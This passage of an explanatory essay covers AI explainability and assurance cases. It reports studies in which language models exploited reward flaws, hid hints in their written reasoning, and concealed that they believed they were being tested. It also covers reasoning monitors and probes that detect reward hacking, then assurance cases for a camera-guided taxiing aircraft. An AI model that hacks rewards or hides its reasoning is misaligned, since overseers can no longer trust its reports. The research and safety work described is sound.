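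Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer an easier explanation, but this written reasoning has become less informative in some recent models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

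Experiments had already found large omissions. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

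In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues found the same in older models. They arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always "A". This and similar biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported biased answers, only one mentioned the bias.

Written reasoning can still be useful as a warning. OpenAI concludes in its report on the Hugging Face breach, which Henry quotes, that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Such a monitor needs only some suspicious passages to work, so it can succeed even when the reasoning leaves out the cause and would be misleading as an explanation.

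### Reading the model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers look for the cause of a model's behaviour in the network itself. Anthropic's team long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that the team had shifted its priorities towards research that can improve safety now or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, but the team has made better progress in translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors and to investigate what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so they could not yet replace a guard on a critical function.

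Anthropic's natural language autoencoders show both the promise and the difficulty of getting explanations from inside a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training two language models together. One turns a list of numbers $a$ from inside the target model into a text $t$, and the other estimates those numbers as $\hat{a}$ using only $t$. Training reduces the difference between $a$ and $\hat{a}$.

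If the estimate is accurate, the text must contain information about the numbers. But the text may not mean what a person takes it to mean, because the two models could develop their own code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, and they checked their main findings with independent methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write this down.

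A probe is a narrower tool, a small classifier that looks for one pattern in a model's internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat on tasks, and that the company's probes can detect it in real time. However, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) warns that probes find correlations, not necessarily causes. A pattern that accompanies cheating is enough to trigger an alarm, but removing the pattern might not stop the cheating.

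To show that internal activity causes a behaviour, researchers have to change that activity and check whether the behaviour changes. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, did this using 129 two-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered perfectly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user intended harm, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the fall to an internal pattern associated with refusal, which made the model attend less to the correct answer. Suppressing that pattern raised accuracy to 93%. This is good evidence of a cause, but Goel and colleagues present it as preliminary, and it concerns one narrow behaviour in a fairly small model.

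Google DeepMind's researchers also turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems with measurable results, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They judged that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps. The behaviour of these models is the hardest to reconstruct from a log.

### Testing an explanation by its predictions

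An explanation that identifies the real cause should help people predict what the model will do next. Hase and Bansal tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They asked people to predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations of its earlier decisions, and compared five explanation methods on text and tables of data. Only a few methods clearly helped, and only on some tasks. People's opinions of an explanation did not indicate how much it helped them, so an assessor should not accept an explanation just because it sounds convincing.

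Engineers could test an explanation of the missed pedestrian in the same way. Suppose they suspect, from an interpretability tool's output, that version 7.3 merges people in pale clothes with white vans. Before running the network on new scenes, they would write down their prediction that it will miss many people in pale coats beside white vans, but few in dark coats or beside dark vans. If it misses 40 of 100 in the first group and 2 of 100 in the second, the explanation has passed a demanding test. If it misses 20 of 100 in each group, clothing is not the main cause.

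The same test works for an explanation that came from the logs or an engineer's guess, so it is a fair way to compare the two sides. Researchers could plant hidden faults in several perception networks and divide the investigators into two groups. Both groups would get the records and unlimited replays, but only one would get interpretability tools. If the group with the tools found more faults or predicted more failures in new scenes, assessors would have good reason to ask for evidence from inside the model. If it did no better, records and replay would be enough for those faults.

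Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a comparable test on language models. AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the text-translation tool did better than those with the comparison methods, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. This supports looking inside the model, at least for language models. A car's perception network needs its own test, with faults that appear only in rare scenes, because ordinary testing would find common faults.

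## Can an assurance case join the evidence and survive updates?

Before an aircraft or car enters service, and again after every update, somebody has to decide whether the proofs, test results, logs and explanations together justify relying on it. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim. When the claim is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, date the idea to the 1970s and its now familiar diagrams to the 1990s. Supporters value the method because it exposes gaps between pieces of evidence, while critics say it mainly helps companies convince themselves that their claims are true.

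### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the monitor detects every departure in time". Evidence is a record of an observation or experiment, such as test results. An argument explains why the evidence, or smaller claims, establish a larger claim. It usually relies on assumptions, for example that engineers tested the software version that will enter service.

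A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Some defeaters weaken the evidence without contradicting the claim, for example when engineers ran too few tests. Others, such as a recording in which the monitor missed a departure, contradict the claim.

Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), rectangles contain claims, parallelograms show how a claim divides into smaller ones, circles at the bottom refer to the evidence, and ovals beside the claims contain assumptions.

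Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter version of the method. They want the larger claim in a case to follow necessarily from the smaller ones, which in many existing cases only make it likely. An argument that deals with hazards one by one, for example, also needs evidence that the list of hazards is complete. Engineers must record each defeater and either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

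Assurance 2.0 also requires evidence to distinguish a claim $c$ from its opposite. One measure of how well evidence $e$ does this is

$$\frac{P(e \mid c) - P(e \mid \text{not } c)}{P(e \mid c) + P(e \mid \text{not } c)}$$

Suppose a sound monitor would pass an easy test 95% of the time and an unsound one 76% of the time. A pass then scores only 0.11 as evidence that the monitor is sound. If a sound monitor would also pass a harder test 95% of the time, but an unsound one only 5% of the time, a pass on that test scores 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby rarely recommend calculating such numbers, but they want assessors to ask how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. In their own example, evidence that software for judging test results worked on the previous version of a system may be worthless if the requirements have since changed.

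### An argument for an aircraft that taxis by camera

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet is a neural network like the one in the taxiing drone, but it estimates the aircraft's heading as well as its distance from the centre line. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) separates the job of following the line from the safety goal of staying on the surface, and lists night, rain and crosswinds among the conditions such a system may face.

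The top claim here is that the aircraft stays on the runway while taxiing. Since the network can make mistakes, the argument relies on a guard, and a simple version has four subclaims:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects a departure in time | Proof of its logic; measured position errors | The satellite position drifts further than the stated error | Compare it with other sensors, and stop if the uncertainty grows too large |
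| The stopping action keeps the aircraft on the runway | Braking tests at each permitted speed and on each permitted surface | The runway is more slippery than in the tests | Lower the speed limit, or stop using the system on that surface |
| The network cannot disable, delay or corrupt the monitor or the brakes | Partitioning analysis; timing tests; attempts to send commands around the guard | A maintenance connection lets the network's computer command the brakes | Remove the connection and repeat the tests |
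| The aircraft taxis only within its operating domain | Tests of the checks on weather, light and runway | The airport has changed its runway markings | Suspend use until engineers have checked the new markings |

The four subclaims do not quite establish the top claim. A tyre could burst and pull the aircraft off the runway even if the network and its guard worked perfectly. Engineers must either add a fifth subclaim, that the tyres, steering and brakes meet their existing standards, or limit the top claim to departures that the network causes. They might have missed this gap if the argument only had to be plausible.

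The first two subclaims also depend on each other. Suppose the runway is 45 m wide and the aircraft's outer wheels are 4 m from its middle. From the centre line, it can then move $w$ = 18.5 m sideways before a wheel leaves the surface. If the monitor's position error is at most $e$, it must order a stop before the measured distance from the centre line exceeds

$$y_{\max} = w - e - \left(vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}\right)\sin\theta$$

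where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the total delay, $b$ the braking deceleration and $\theta$ the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centre line. At 10 m/s, with a delay of 1 s, braking at 2 m/s² and an angle of 20°, the aircraft moves 12 m sideways before it stops. With a position error of 2 m, the limit is 4.5 m.

On a wet runway where the brakes slow the aircraft at only 1 m/s², it would move 20.5 m sideways, so even a stop ordered at the centre line would come too late. Slowing to 5 m/s would raise the limit to 10.5 m. The monitor's threshold is therefore valid only for a particular speed and surface, and the assurance case has to record both.

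*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a case in which the network mistook a runway marking for the centre line and steered the simulated aircraft off the runway. This failure is a defeater for any argument that relies on the network alone. A monitor that also looks for painted lines might make the same mistake.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studied a monitor that checks inside the network for patterns that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after several consecutive failures. Of 11,108 test images, 82% passed. The network put the aircraft's heading in the correct one of three ranges for 76% of the images that passed, compared with 70% of all images. In a mathematical model of the whole system,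 the check made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far.

The model treats each new image as an independent chance to pass, which puts the probability of three consecutive failures at only 0.6%. But two images taken moments apart in the same glare will often fail together. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the images in service resemble the test images, which is what the operating-domain subclaim has to establish.

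### What Collins Aerospace demonstrated

The aircraft-equipment company Collins Aerospace and three research partners built a guard for Boeing's taxiing platform, with support from DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line without the network. One uses satellite navigation, another uses conventional image processing, and the third uses inertial sensors, which measure acceleration. The system selects the estimate with the highest confidence, then lets the aircraft continue, slows it or stops it. Slowing gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary stops.

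The three estimates are not fully separate. The system corrects the satellite-based estimate using the image-based one, then starts the inertial estimate from the better of the two. A camera error could therefore spread to all three, which would be a defeater for the first subclaim.

The engineers described the architecture in AADL, a machine-readable language for specifying a system's components and connections. A tool called AGREE checked the contracts between components, and another called Resolute linked the assurance argument to the same model. *Resolute* (2014) explains that the tool can immediately flag a design change that might invalidate part of the argument. If somebody connected the network directly to the brakes, a suitable rule would show that the isolation subclaim no longer held. But the model must match the real aircraft, because Resolute cannot detect a cable that is missing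 from the model.

To test the guard, the engineers deliberately used badly trained networks. One trained only on morning images taxied the aircraft at 4 p.m., and another trained only on afternoon images taxied it at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. The runs show that the parts can work together, but Cofer reports no failure rate, and unfamiliar light is one of many possible problems. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always find monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network.

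### Limiting the work after an update

Developers have good reasons to retrain a network like this. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to find failures in Boeing's system, identified their causes and retrained the network. Retraining eliminated several types of failure and improved the system's overall performance.

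After retraining, engineers can keep the braking tests and the proof of the monitor's logic. But they would have to repeat Păsăreanu and colleagues' check, because retraining changes the patterns inside the network.

Retraining could also invalidate the stopping calculation, which assumed that the aircraft never turns more than 20° from the centre line. If only the old network's gentle steering kept the aircraft within 20°, a new network might turn more sharply and make the 4.5 m limit unsafe. If conventional software enforces the 20° limit, the calculation remains valid.

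Modular arguments make such dependencies explicit. The stopping module would assume a speed of at most 10 m/s, an angle of at most 20° and a dry runway, and guarantee that the aircraft moves no more than 12 m sideways. Engineers then need to reopen the module only if an update changes it or breaks one of its assumptions.

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) note that engineers still maintain safety cases largely by hand, which is expensive and prone to error. They want software to do more of this work. Their tool automatically rebuilds the corresponding GSN argument when the specification or the results of a probability analysis change. Their example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store, slows down when radiation rises and stops if it rises too far.

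In the full design, monitors would also reopen a claim when one of its assumptions failed in service. After an update, the software would classify claims as valid, invalid or uncertain, and estimate the cost of replacing the evidence. So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have implemented only the pre-deployment part, and engineers still have to link the results of a second verification method by hand. The work shows that software can keep part of an argument up to date, but not yet that a whole case can survive years of updates.

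Updates are harder to manage when another company controls the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications depend on a large language model that its supplier may change without notice. The application's owner then has evidence about a version that is no longer running. The paper offers reusable argument templates, including one for updates, and applies its approach to a government system that evaluates tenders. The owner can use a template as a reminder to repeat the tests, but only after learning that the model has changed.

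The US Defense Department faces the same problem with weapons and intelligence software. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes making a system's assured status depend on checks repeated at regular intervals and after significant events.

### UL 4600 and safety performance indicators

UL 4600 is the best-known standard that uses this approach for self-driving vehicles. It requires a safety case and gives long lists of topics for the case's writers to consider. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) reports that the third edition, from March 2023, added self-driving trucks.

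According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the UL 4600 standard defines "safe" as having an acceptable level of risk, and the safety case itself specifies what is acceptable. This flexibility suits a new technology, but a company could set itself an easy target, so reviewers have to examine the target as well as the argument.

Safety case writers may soon have more guidance. A US Consumer Product Safety Commission notice, *Artificial Intelligence UL 4600 STANDARD FOR SAFETY Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2026), announced an April meeting at which the UL 4600 committee would discuss adding an example safety case. In the same month, *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) presented UL 4600 as a complement to ISO 5083, another standard for automated driving.

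UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which test the claims while the system is in service. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, such as runway departures, from leading indicators, which count warning signs, such as failed handovers to a backup. UL 4600 does not allow companies to rely on lagging indicators alone.

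*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) illustrates the reason with invented figures for a taxiing aircraft. When the system can't see the runway markings, it should stop using the network and switch to a backup. It did so in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%, so the indicator allows at most two failures in ten taxi operations under the same conditions.

After the aircraft enters service, the operator lets the network stay in control for longer so that aircraft clear the runway faster. The switch then fails four times in ten operations, which breaches the threshold. The combined success rate falls to

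$$\frac{24+6}{32+10} \approx 71\%$$

The four failures also suggest that the markings are obscured more often than expected. With both changes, the estimated risk of leaving the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the risk rises to about 24 per 100,000, or 15 times the original level.

Even at that rate, the chance of completing 1,000 operations without a runway departure would be about 79%, so an operator who counted only departures would probably see no reason to reverse the changes. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margins "practical drift".

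However, ten operations are too few for a dependable alarm. If the switch still worked exactly 75% of the time, it would fail at least three times in about 47% of sets of ten operations. Engineers need longer observation periods, or thresholds that allow for chance, if operators are to take a breach seriously. Longer periods are hard to achieve if each update weakens the earlier record, and Koopman's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) suggests that updates may arrive every week.

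### Nimrod, Leveson and the problem of bias

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, and that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. He found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had treated the safety case as a formality and left many hazards unresolved.

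Nancy Leveson, who co-ran the 1986 experiment on independent software versions, offered a more general explanation in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, a tendency known as confirmation bias. She recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

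Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) largely agree with the diagnosis. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, they call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards of assurance. Their main remedies are defeaters, independent reviewers, and countercases arguing that the top claim is false. For the taxiing aircraft, someone would have to write the strongest case that it will leave the runway, perhaps starting with the marking that the network mistook for the centre line.

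These remedies directly address Leveson's objection, but judging by Nimrod, they are probably not enough. An unresolved hazard is already a defeater, and people approved the aircraft with many hazards unresolved. Reviewers therefore need the authority to refuse approval while a serious defeater remains unanswered.

Critics can also point to commercial aviation, which owes its excellent safety record mainly to detailed development standards, not explicit safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that no modern airliner has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. They attribute software-related accidents to errors in the requirements, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not address the danger of a single faulty sensor. A safety case might help with such errors if reviewers used it to question assumptions, but much less if they only checked that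 every box in the diagram had evidence.

Autonomous systems also lack equally well-tested standards. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, published detailed safety objectives for them but did not yet consider those objectives "proven through use".

### Can anyone put a number on confidence?

Some researchers assign a probability to each claim and combine these into a figure for the whole case. Suppose engineers are 95% confident in each of the four taxiing subclaims. If the doubts are independent, the engineers can be about 81% confident that all four hold. If they divide the same argument into 20 subclaims and again assign 95% to each, the figure falls to 36%, although nothing about the aircraft has changed. The result depends heavily on how the engineers divide the argument and how they chose the 95%.

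In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods for calculating confidence in an assurance case. They found that supporters had usually offered illustrative examples instead of experiments or historical studies, and that the methods could produce implausible results. They recommended further validation before anyone relied on the figures to approve a critical system.

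Bloomfield and Rushby respond by making the logic of the argument as strict as possible and using numbers mainly to explore how much a doubt matters. When engineers combine doubts, they can add them as a cautious worst case. If four subclaims each carry a 5% doubt, the chance that at least one is false is at most 20%. This bound doesn't rely on the questionable assumption that the doubts are independent, but people still have to justify each 5%.

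### Do safety cases make systems safer?

There is little direct evidence on whether assurance cases reduce accidents. In a 2017 report for NASA, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 publications and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners about the benefits of assurance cases. Such evidence can show how engineers use the cases and why they value them, but not how the cases affect accident rates. The Nimrod accident shows that a bad safety case can give false reassurance, but it isn't evidence that good ones fail to help.

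A blind review could test whether the structure helps people find mistakes. Researchers could plant several flaws in the taxiing case, such as missing tests on a wet runway, a 20° limit that no component enforces, and a hidden connection from the network to the brakes. Some reviewers would receive a structured case with defeaters, and others the same evidence in an ordinary report. The researchers would compare how many flaws each group found, how long it took, and how many faults it reported in sound versions. If the UL 4600 committee publishes its example, researchers could repeat the test with it.

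Researchers would have to compare the claims in assurance cases with later incidents to find out whether safety improves in service. Companies would deposit dated copies of their cases with an independent body before deployment and after each update. After an incident, investigators would check whether the case had identified the hazard, which claim had failed, and whether an indicator had given a warning. Researchers would also need to compare these systems with similar ones that have no assurance case, because careful companies may both write better cases and build safer systems.
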